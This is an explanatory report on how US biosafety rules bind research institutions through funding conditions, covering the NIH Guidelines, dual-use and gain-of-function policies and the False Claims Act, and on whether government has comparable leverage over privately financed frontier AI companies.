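# Research funding conditions in biosafety, and whether government has an equivalent hold over privately financed frontier AI

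## What funding conditions are, and who pays for biology and for frontier AI

In the United States, biosafety rules apply to most university laboratories as a condition of their research funding. A university that takes money for genetic-engineering research from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, agrees to follow the NIH Guidelines, rules first issued in 1976 for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. If the university ignores them, NIH can suspend or end its grants. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and get their money from investors, cloud companies and customers. They have few federal grants to lose, so a rule enforced by withdrawing grants would have little effect on them.

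Government may have another hold over these companies that could serve the same purpose as grants in biology. Judging that requires knowing how grants work as a mechanism and who pays whom.

### How a funding condition works

A funding condition is a requirement that a recipient accepts in return for public money. The funder enforces it by suspending or ending the funding, or by barring the recipient from getting more.

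A recipient agrees to a funding condition, whereas a statute binds everyone within its terms whether or not they consent. The federal ban on biological weapons, for example, applies to a hobbyist in a garage as much as to a university. A licensing requirement makes an activity illegal without prior permission. With few exceptions, anyone in the United States who wants to keep anthrax bacteria must first register with the government, whoever pays for the work. Under a funding condition the activity stays legal, and a laboratory that dislikes the terms can in principle do the same work with other funding. This option is more limited in biology, because one NIH grant for work of this kind brings all such work at the institution under the Guidelines, including work that others pay for. A voluntary pledge also rests on consent, but government has no money to withhold from a company that breaks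 one, so the only penalty is any embarrassment that follows.

These categories overlap a little. For example, Congress can write a funding condition into a statute, which gives it the force of law over recipients, but they can still avoid it by declining the money.

Whether a condition changes anyone's behaviour comes down to a rough calculation, familiar from the economics of crime. A recipient complies when

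*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the funder catches a breach and acts on it, *L* is the value of what the recipient would then lose, and *C* is the cost of complying. Take a laboratory with $5 million in grants and a rule that costs $100,000 to follow (the numbers are invented). If the laboratory sees a 5% chance of getting caught and losing the lot, the expected loss from cheating is $250,000, and it does better to comply. Cut the grants to $1 million and the expected loss falls to $50,000, so cheating is now cheaper. The same thing happens if the grants stay at $5 million and the chance of detection drops to 1%.

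Two points about the test matter a good deal for AI. First, *L* is a net figure, so a recipient that could replace a lost grant next month from another source has lost very little. Second, a recipient can openly turn the money down instead of taking it and cheating. Detection then doesn't matter, because the recipient is certain to lose the money. So *p* is 1, and the choice depends only on whether *L* is bigger than *C*. An AI company offered a small grant with expensive safety terms can refuse it without deceiving anyone.

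The test leaves out other reasons scientists follow safety rules, such as habit, professional pride and the wish to avoid infection. If *L* and *C* included these motives, the formula could explain any behaviour. It is better to use it only for the compliance that funding secures, since that is the part in doubt when there is no grant.

### Who pays for life-science research

Congress gave NIH $47.5 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). In fiscal 2023, NIH sent nearly 82% of its budget outside the agency through grants, contracts and other awards, which supported more than 300,000 people at over 2,500 hospitals, medical schools, universities and other research institutions.

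That sum is less secure than it looks. The administration asked for $27.9 billion for 2026, a cut of about 40%, but Congress refused. If the cut had gone through, *L* would have shrunk at institutions across the country without any change to the safety rules.

The federal government paid for 55% of the $117.7 billion that US universities spent on research of all kinds in fiscal 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The figures come from the Higher Education Research and Development (HERD) survey, a yearly census of research spending at 925 universities and colleges. The life sciences accounted for $66.8 billion of the total. The federal government paid $36.6 billion of that, including $30.9 billion from the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. In the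 biological and biomedical sciences alone, excluding clinical and agricultural research, the federal share was about 61%.

The same survey has a line for computer science, and it is worth setting beside the one for biology.

| Who paid for university research, fiscal 2024 | Life sciences | Computer and information sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | $36.6 billion (55%) | $2.6 billion (66%) |
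| Universities' own funds | $16.1 billion (24%) | $0.86 billion (22%) |
| Business | $4.3 billion (6%) | $0.19 billion (5%) |
| Nonprofit organisations | $4.1 billion (6%) | $0.11 billion (3%) |
| State and local government | $3.5 billion (5%) | $0.10 billion (2%) |
| Other | $2.2 billion (3%) | $0.11 billion (3%) |

Academic computer science depends on federal money more than academic biology does. A safety condition attached to federal grants would therefore be effective in academic computer science, but universities do not train frontier models.

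The survey also makes biology look more publicly funded than it is, because it counts only university spending and leaves out drug companies' own laboratories. PhRMA, the companies' American trade association, has put its members' research spending at around $100 billion a year in recent surveys, some of it abroad. That is about twice the NIH budget. Grant conditions therefore already have little influence over a large part of biology, which matters when using the field as a model for AI.

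### Who pays for frontier AI

Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of companies build most of the data centres that hold them. The largest operators, called hyperscalers, include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Financial reporters usually add Meta, which builds on the same scale for its own use.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an independent tally of company reports, puts these four companies' expected 2026 spending on buildings and equipment at $720 to $740 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. These are forecasts, but the companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September. A slightly narrower count on a Turkish finance site, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), puts their spending in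 the first nine months of 2026 at $496.7 billion, nearly double the $257.4 billion they spent in the same months of 2025. Not all of this is for AI (Amazon also builds warehouses), and a good part of the AI spending goes to serving customers rather than training new models.

Customers paid for nearly all of this spending. The four companies took in $498 billion in cash from their operations over those nine months. But the margin is shrinking. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Borrowing fills some of the gap. The same four companies and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds between January and September, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

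Ownership of AI computing clusters has shifted the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., April 2025) examined about 500 large clusters and found that companies' share of their total computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. These percentages are rough because the dataset covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The data also end before most of the spending described above.

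Google and Meta can train models out of their own earnings. Anthropic and OpenAI have needed outsiders, and outsiders have been generous.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record. A private share sale alongside it brought the total to more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is over twice NIH's annual budget. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists the buyers in the private sale as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All of them make chips or rent out computing, which AI developers buy.

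Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to the summary of the company's prospectus in AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that is an accounting adjustment that arose because the company's own value went up. The operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). American securities rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, so the figures for 2024 and 2025 should be reliable. Companies do not have to audit part-year figures, so it is safest to treat Anthropic's 2026 numbers as unaudited.

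According to the prospectus, Anthropic has also committed to spend $518 billion on infrastructure, including at least $110 billion with Amazon and at least $114.5 billion with Google.

OpenAI is not publicly traded, and what outsiders know of its finances comes from unaudited figures given in investor briefings or by unnamed sources. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reports that the company raised $15 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It also reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter and had an operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports "annualized" revenue of about $50 billion, which projects the current pace of sales over twelve months and is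 not revenue the company has booked. It adds that this pace had not risen in two months.

OpenAI's last round before November raised $122 billion in March, at a valuation of $852 billion. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) records a $110 billion investment in February, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Since $730 billion plus $122 billion equals $852 billion, the February investment appears to be part of the March total and should not be added to it.

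OpenAI loses as much as it earns, so it depends on funders who could hurt it by ending their support. These funders are not federal agencies, but some are backed by foreign governments. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's November round, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Nairametrics also reports that Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI in February.

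Federal research money is very small beside these sums. The federal government gave university computer science $2.6 billion in fiscal 2024, including $1.15 billion from the Department of Defense and $0.91 billion from the National Science Foundation (NSF), according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*. That total covers all of computing, not just AI, but excludes work at national laboratories and in companies. The four big builders are spending about $2 billion a day in 2026, so they spend the equivalent of a year's federal support for academic computer science in roughly 32 hours.

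Federal money still matters a lot for AI research in biology. *Federal funding underpins American research across 'hot' AI + bio research clusters*, by Batalis, examined fifteen fast-growing groups of papers that combine the two fields. Only about a third of the papers had funding information, but among those 9,109 papers, governments were by far the leading funders, and NIH and NSF together supported thousands. A university group that trains a model on protein or virus data may therefore have a lot of grant money at stake, unlike OpenAI.

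Public money also paid for much of the research that today's companies build on. The Office of Naval Research supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early ancestor of today's neural networks, in the 1950s. *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), a submission to the White House from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, credits NSF grants with producing the groundwork for AI. The think tank was arguing for more science funding, which gave it a reason to make this claim, but few would dispute the history. This past funding doesn't help a regulator now, because a grant that ended decades ago can't be suspended, and its terms bound the university that took the money, not the companies its graduates later founded.

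## How the NIH guidelines bind a whole institution

NIH funds research but has no general power to regulate it. It wrote the rules for genetic engineering because it was funding much of the work and the scientists involved had asked for rules.

### The scientists' pause and the first Guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside living cells. Nobody knew how dangerous the resulting organisms might be. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked researchers to voluntarily postpone certain high-risk experiments, and called for guidelines on reviewing and conducting such research. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to examine the hazards, and also supported guidelines. Shipp and Patterson (2003), two NIH officials, tell this history in *The National Institutes of Health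 System for Enhancing the Science*. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, announced the first NIH Guidelines in June 1976.

In its environmental impact statement on the Guidelines, NIH listed several alternatives, including no action, a ban on NIH funding for all recombinant DNA experiments, and general federal regulation of all such research. But NIH could not regulate the whole field on its own authority, and bills in Congress to extend the rules to private industry failed. The 1976 Guidelines therefore applied only to researchers who took NIH's money. People with other funding, even from another federal agency, had no duty to follow them.

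Other agencies soon adopted the rules for their own grants and, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, could enforce them in the same way.

NIH could change these rules as evidence came in, without a vote in Congress, which gave them a clear advantage over a statute. At first an expert panel, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, reviewed every experiment. Shipp and Patterson explain that NIH dropped this requirement for one type of work after another as the risks turned out to be low. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, recalls a long fight over revisions that NIH finished in December 1978. Still, NIH amended the Guidelines 28 times between 1994 and 2024.

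### From one grant to every laboratory

The NIH guidelines begin to apply to an institution when it accepts NIH money for research with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids. Roughly, these are DNA or RNA molecules that have been spliced together and can replicate in a living cell, or that have been made or copied chemically. The current version, issued in April 2024 (NIH, 2024), defines an institution as any public or private entity, so a company that takes a grant for this work has the same duties as a university.

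NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, part of the standard terms for its grants, makes the NIH Guidelines compulsory, despite their name, for any institution that accepts the money.

From then on, the Guidelines apply to all research of this kind that the institution conducts or sponsors, "irrespective of the source of funding". The word "conducts" accounts for most of this reach because it covers every laboratory on the premises, while "sponsors" extends it to work done elsewhere. For example, if a company with a relevant NIH grant pays an outside laboratory to run an experiment, the Guidelines apply to that experiment even if the laboratory has never received NIH funding.

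The institution must then set up an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and register it with NIH. The committee needs at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution, to represent the surrounding community. It reviews each proposed project and decides which of four containment levels the laboratory must use for the organisms. These range from work on an ordinary bench, where scientists wear protective clothing and wash their hands afterwards, to work in a sealed facility with airlocks and its own air supply. The committee also checks the facilities, procedures and staff training.

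The amount of review depends on the risk. The examples below come from Shipp and Patterson, and the approvals match the 2024 text.

| Who must approve | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody (exempt) | Buying genetically modified mice that need only the lowest containment level |
| IBC, but work can start once the committee has notice | Creating such mice |
| IBC, before work starts | Testing a modified microbe in animals at the second containment level or above |
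| IBC and NIH staff, before work starts | Cloning the gene for a toxin so potent that under 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight is typically lethal |
| IBC and the NIH director, before work starts | Giving a microbe a drug resistance it does not acquire naturally, where this could make a disease harder to control |

Most decisions therefore stay inside the institution. NIH sees few experiments in advance and depends on reports of what goes wrong. Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within 30 days, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. They must report some accidents immediately, including any spill that clearly exposes someone at the second containment level and any possible exposure at the two highest levels. Anyone who knows of a breach can also report it. Since June 2025, institutions have also had to post IBC meeting minutes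 online.

The penalties for a breach depend on who funded the project. If NIH did, it can suspend, limit or end that grant and the institution's other NIH grants for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research. If someone else did, NIH can act only against those other grants. In either case, NIH's other option is to require its prior approval for any or all recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid projects at the institution. This doesn't directly take away grant money, but a large university may run hundreds of these projects, and waiting for NIH to approve each one could be worse than losing a grant.

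Most IBC members can work for the same institution as the researchers they review, and that institution stands to lose money if NIH finds a breach. The institution therefore has good reason to catch problems early, but also some reason to keep quiet about the ones it misses.

The NIH guidelines cover the whole institution because biosafety only works if everyone at a facility practises it, according to both Shipp and Patterson and a set of training slides, *Overview of the NIH Guidelines*. This argument makes sense for laboratories in the same building. They share corridors, equipment, waste systems and cleaners, so a group's own precautions give it little protection if the group next door is careless.

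Shared buildings can't justify the whole rule, though, because it also covers campuses a hundred miles apart and projects that an institution sponsors elsewhere. Shipp and Patterson offer another justification that fits these cases better: NIH is responsible for public money and should give it only to institutions that will spend it safely. On this view, how an institution handles its privately funded work is evidence of whether it deserves a grant. This reasoning could apply to any funder and any dangerous technology, whereas the argument from shared buildings depends on facts about laboratories.

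### One experiment at a university and at a company

Suppose a charitable foundation gives a university laboratory $300,000 to test a genetically modified strain of *Salmonella* in mice, as a step towards a vaccine. The laboratory has no NIH money. Another laboratory at the university has a $2 million NIH grant for research with modified viruses. (The sums are invented.)

The virus grant brings the *Salmonella* project under the Guidelines, as NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) of Interest to IBCs* (2009) confirms. Researchers have not always known this. NIH (2002) reminded them in a notice that privately funded projects count, and a year later Shipp and Patterson still wrote that people often failed to understand this.

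So the researcher must get the IBC's approval before starting. The committee would probably choose the second containment level, where the laboratory restricts entry, decontaminates waste and uses a safety cabinet for work that might release droplets into the air. If a spill splashes a technician, the university must tell NIH immediately.

Now suppose the researcher skips the committee and NIH finds out. NIH can't take back the foundation's $300,000. But it can suspend the $2 million virus grant, although the people who hold it did nothing wrong, or require the university to get NIH's approval for every project of this kind. The researcher might lose nothing directly. But the university would lose a good deal, and it controls the researcher's job, laboratory space and access to animals. NIH has leverage over the university, so the university has to control its staff. In the compliance test,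 *L* is the $2 million, even though the experiment had $300,000 in funding, none of it from NIH.

If the experiment moved to a company with no NIH grant, but used the same foundation money, mice and bacteria, the technician would face the same risk from a spill. The Guidelines, however, would no longer require an IBC or a report to NIH, and NIH would have no grant to suspend. A local ordinance, a state regulation or the foundation's own contract might still require the company to follow the Guidelines. The company might also follow them voluntarily, as many institutions without NIH funding do. If the foundation itself had NIH money for recombinant research, the Guidelines would apply to the project because the foundation would be its sponsor.

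The Guidelines make a further exception for medicines. Suppose the university had developed the vaccine strain with NIH money, and the company wanted to test it in people. The Guidelines would apply to the trial if the university sponsored it or took part in it, including through a research collaboration or a contract. Supplying the bacteria would not be enough on its own. NIH money can therefore bind later work at a company only while the institution that developed the material stays involved.

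The company can also turn down NIH money, which the university can't realistically do. Suppose NIH offers the company a $300,000 grant for one project with modified bacteria, and the company already runs forty privately funded projects of the same general kind. If following the Guidelines costs $10,000 a project, accepting the grant adds $400,000 in costs on the existing projects alone, so the company does better to refuse. A university with $50 million in relevant grants would readily accept the same terms.

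Institution-wide reach therefore makes a funding condition much stronger over bodies that already depend on the funder. It also makes a first grant less attractive to bodies that don't, and may keep them out of the system altogether. A similar rule for AI companies would have the same problem, because the more private work a company does, the more work it would bring under the rule by accepting a small amount of public money.

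### The draft policy of August 2026

On 19 August 2026, after almost a year of public meetings, NIH published a draft policy that would replace the Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains the full text of the *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy for Research Involving Biohazards*. NIH took comments on the draft until 19 October.

The biggest change is in what the rules cover. The Guidelines apply to a technique. A laboratory that grows unmodified tuberculosis bacteria falls outside them, while one that adds a harmless marker gene to a mild pathogen falls inside. The draft starts from the hazard. It would cover laboratory research that may put human health at risk and that involves natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, or toxins, prions and similar proteins. Genetically modified plants would drop out. (A separate government-wide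 policy of July 2026, which NIH is also putting into effect, bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.)

The draft would also change which grants bring an institution under the rules. At present, only a grant for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research does so. Under the draft, any NIH funding would, so a hospital whose only NIH grant paid for a survey of sleeping habits would have to apply the policy to its privately funded work with live pathogens. The table of changes that NIH (2026) published alongside the draft doesn't spell this out, but for some institutions the change could matter as much as the new list of hazards.

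The draft would also increase the possible penalties. The Guidelines put at risk only NIH money for recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid research. The draft would remove that limit and let NIH add special terms to awards or terminate them. A breach could also count against the institution in later funding decisions. For a university with a few gene-editing grants and a great deal of other NIH money, *L* could increase many times over, though grant regulations would still govern what NIH could do in a particular case.

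Today, institutions register an IBC and update its details each year. The draft would also require a senior official to sign a written assurance that the institution will comply, and NIH would have to approve the assurance before any covered research could go ahead. The approval would last up to four years, and NIH could restrict or withdraw it. This comes close to a licence for the institution, except that an institution could still escape the requirement by giving up its NIH funding.

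The draft would give the public far more information about accidents. Incident reports are now available through freedom of information requests, so someone has to know to ask. Under the draft, institutions would post every report on their websites for at least five years, including reports of minor incidents that never go to NIH. For serious incidents, the institution would have to notify NIH within 24 hours, send a full report within 30 days, and later post NIH's final response. NIH (2026) has drafted a standard template that institutions would have to use, so that outsiders could compare reports across institutions.

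Publication should raise *p*, the chance that a breach has consequences, by making it harder to hide a pattern of accidents. It could also backfire, because a university that must publish every animal bite has a reason to decide that some bites are too trivial to write up. The draft would partly address this by creating a national centre to collect confidential, voluntary reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports against an institution's funding unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. Aviation safety has long used a similar arrangement, in which people report more because reporting is less likely to get them punished.

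In other respects the draft would make compliance easier. An IBC currently cannot delegate its reviews to a single member or a small group, but the draft would allow this for lower-risk research, such as work with well-understood cell lines. It is hard to predict how much time this would save overall, because the draft's wider scope would also send committees many projects they don't have to review today.

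The draft policy would keep the same legal basis. It would apply as a term of NIH funding, and institutions without that funding would only be encouraged to follow it. In a meeting with NIH officials, representatives of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, asked for a policy that applied to everyone and for Congress to write it into law, according to a summary by NIH (2026). NIH did ask for comments on how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it doesn't fund, but it still can't require them to comply without new legislation.

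NIH planned to finish the policy in the autumn of 2026, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026), a set of slides from a public meeting in February. No final version had appeared by early December, about six weeks after comments closed, so the April 2024 Guidelines still apply. Under the draft, the new rules would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final text and would then cover existing awards as well as new ones.

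## How dual-use research policy uses the same funding condition

In 2011 two research groups partly funded by NIH announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. H5N1 rarely passed from person to person, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The groups wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic, and which changes to look for in wild birds. Critics feared a laboratory accident, or that someone would use the published methods to make a weapon.

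The NIH Guidelines mainly cover containment. They did not require anyone to decide whether an experiment was too dangerous to fund, or its results too dangerous to publish. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, written just after the halt ended, reported that H5N1 researchers had voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year while governments considered what to do. The White House responded, then and since, by attaching more conditions to federal research money.

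### Four policies, 2012 to 2024

The first policy, issued in March 2012, required federal agencies to search the projects they funded for dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. A project counted if it used one of fifteen listed agents or toxins, such as H5N1, Ebola virus or the anthrax bacterium, and involved one of seven kinds of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible. The agency could then write safety measures into the grant or decline to fund the work. Because agencies reviewed only their own projects, the policy did not cover research without federal money.

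In September 2014 the White House added a requirement that universities set up a review committee and check relevant projects themselves. Like the NIH Guidelines, this policy applied to the whole institution. An institution that took any federal money for life-science research had to review all its work with the fifteen agents, including work that others paid for. The White House only encouraged institutions without such money to do the same.

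A month later the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked privately funded scientists to stop as well, but it had no grants to withhold if they refused.

The pause lasted until December 2017, when NIH's parent department adopted a new kind of review. White House guidance from that January had asked agencies to examine projects likely to produce an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen before funding them. Such a pathogen is roughly a microbe that laboratory work has made more transmissible or virulent and that could spread widely and kill many people. Under the new review, department scientists from outside the funding institute would assess the risks before any money went out.

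This review applied only to work the department was considering funding. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the mice in one experiment. University officials said the study fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2014 policy did cover privately funded work at universities, but the COVID-19 virus was not one of the fifteen agents it listed.

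The May 2024 policy combined dual-use research and enhanced pandemic pathogens in one framework. It would have sent more studies for special review but was narrower than a proposal from the year before, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the policy "vastly expands" the list of agents and experiments needing review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter rules, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed at how little the public would learn about risky projects.

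Privately funded research remained the main gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) described it as generally outside federal policy, apart from the registration rules for especially dangerous agents such as anthrax. It also stated that earlier policies had not covered research without federal funding. Given the 2014 policy, that is slightly overstated, but it is true of any company or institute that took no federal money.

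### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. Two days later NIH withdrew the rules, which universities had spent a year preparing for.

The order directed agencies to end funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. In the United States, it called for agencies to suspend such research at least until the new policy was ready. On 7 May, NIH stopped accepting new applications for DGOF research and told existing grantees to check their own work for it.

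NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually consider it a likely source of a sudden pandemic. Some others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. NIH later suspended at least several more.

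The suspensions show how quickly government can act through funding. NIH didn't have to go to court or show that anyone had broken a law. But because it could act so quickly, it also stopped projects before anyone had worked out exactly what the definition covered.

### What the 2026 policy bans and what it sends to review

The United States Government (2026) released its Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on 28 July, more than ten months late. The policy is dated 20 July and replaces all four earlier policies.

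The policy bars federal funding for DGOF research, which it defines by seven outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting useful immunity to it, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
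6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or recreating an agent that has been eradicated or gone extinct.

The first outcome includes making mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that natural life uses. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the list goes back to a 2004 study called the Fink report. The 2012 policy used nearly the same seven items, but they covered only fifteen agents and led to a review. Now they cover any biological agent, and work that meets the full definition cannot receive any federal money.

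To count as DGOF or potential DGOF, research must involve one of the seven outcomes and be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a crop disease that shuts down exports. Research is DGOF, and ineligible for funding, if it seeks or achieves one of the outcomes or has a "substantial risk" of doing so. It is potential DGOF if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and an agency can still fund it after an outside review. If experts think the outcome is possible but highly unlikely, neither category applies.

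The policy puts no numbers on these thresholds, so two sensible reviewers might disagree about the same project. For example, tuberculosis researchers often grow drug-resistant bacteria to find out how a drug works, which almost inevitably meets the third outcome. Whether the project loses its funding then depends on whether a resistant strain of a slow-spreading disease could cause consequences on the scale the policy describes.

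Under a footnote in the policy, reviewers are to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm to society. But the policy opens with the statement that some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance". It isn't clear whether a large enough benefit can take a project out of the banned category or only help a borderline one.

Suppose a university virologist wants to study how a mild animal virus might adapt to human cells. Before she applies for a federal grant, she must attest in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF research. She concludes that it is potential DGOF research because the virus could gain a new host. She and her university's review committee then write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The university's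 institutional contact for DGOF research must certify under penalty of law that the application is accurate and truthful.

If the agency wants to fund the project, the virologist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place. For example, she might use a version of the virus that cannot reproduce. The plan goes to a single independent review body, which serves every federal agency and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. In a public health emergency, or when national security is at stake, officials can ask it to finish within 30 days.

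If she gets the grant, the plan becomes part of its terms and the university committee checks on her at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly shows signs of a banned result, she must stop at once and tell the committee, the institutional contact and the agency within 24 hours.

The system depends heavily on her first answer. If she had attested that the project carried no such risk, the review body would probably never have seen it. The agency must check each attestation for any proposal it is considering, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. That is far more checking than NIH does under its Guidelines, but the 25% is an upper limit, so the body could comply while auditing almost none.

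### Revocation, ineligibility and the False Claims Act

The policy's penalties are much broader than those in the current NIH Guidelines. An institution that breaks the new policy could lose its current federal funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. An agency can also treat a researcher's violation as a violation by the institution that employs them.

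A university that receives $200 million a year in federal life-science funding (again, an invented figure) would lose $1 billion under a full five-year ban, not counting the grants it already holds. That makes *L* in the compliance test very large. But an agency may hesitate to do that much damage to a university over one laboratory's mistake, and a penalty that nobody expects the agency to use does little to deter violations.

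The False Claims Act allows enforcement that doesn't depend on the funding agency. Congress passed it in 1863 to punish contractors who cheated the Union army. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. If the falsehood concerns compliance with a rule, the rule must be "material", which roughly means that compliance could affect the government's decision to pay. The 2025 order and the 2026 policy are meant to settle this in advance by requiring recipients to agree that compliance is material.

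Ordinary grant penalties mostly affect future funding, although agencies can also recover some costs. The False Claims Act covers money the institution has already spent. If a university obtained a $2 million grant with a knowingly false certification, it could owe up to $6 million in damages. Courts have sometimes disagreed on how to measure the loss when researchers did some useful work. In 2012, a federal appeals court counted the full value of the affected payments as the loss in a case about an NIH training grant at Cornell's medical school.

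The Act also raises *p* by giving laboratory staff a financial reason to report false attestations. A technician who knows that a laboratory leader signed one can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The technician is also likely to know far more about the experiments than an official in Washington. Universities take this seriously, partly because Duke University paid $112.5 million in 2019 to settle a whistleblower's claims about falsified research data.

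But a grant clause cannot settle every case under the False Claims Act. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that calling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant to whether it is material, but not decisive. If an agency keeps paying in full when it knows about a breach, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material, so NIH could weaken the clause by being lenient. The Court also held in 2023 that liability depends on what the defendant actually believed, so an honest mistake about a vague definition isn't fraud. And whistleblowers can't sue a state under the Act, which protects many public universities from their suits.

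The Act has no effect on a company that makes no claims for federal money, which is its most important limit for the comparison with AI.

### Work that the government does not pay for

The policy treats privately funded research differently than the NIH Guidelines do. An institution with federal life-science funding must check all its life-science research against the definitions, whoever pays for it. Each year it must tell its main federal funder about any DGOF or potential DGOF research that has other support. But the policy bars only federal funding. It does not require the institution to end privately funded DGOF research, though it "strongly encourages" the institution to develop procedures to prevent and stop it.

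If a foundation paid for the virologist's project, her university would have to identify and report it, but the project would not have to go to the independent review body. The 2026 policy therefore covers the whole institution mainly for disclosure, whereas the NIH Guidelines also apply their approval and containment rules to privately funded work.

The executive order may go further. It requires every life-science grant to include a term in which the recipient certifies that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" certain research, described as DGOF research "or other life-science research in foreign countries". If "in foreign countries" describes only the second kind, a university must certify that it does no DGOF research anywhere, whoever funds it, unless that work somehow complies with the order. If the phrase describes both kinds, the term covers only work abroad. The 2026 policy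 omits this certification from its own list of grant terms but keeps the order in force, so the term's scope will depend largely on the wording agencies use in their awards.

Institutions with no federal funding have even fewer duties. The policy strongly encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight and warns that failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding "and contracting". The mention of contracting could matter to a biotechnology company that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but would matter little to one that expects to sell only to private customers.

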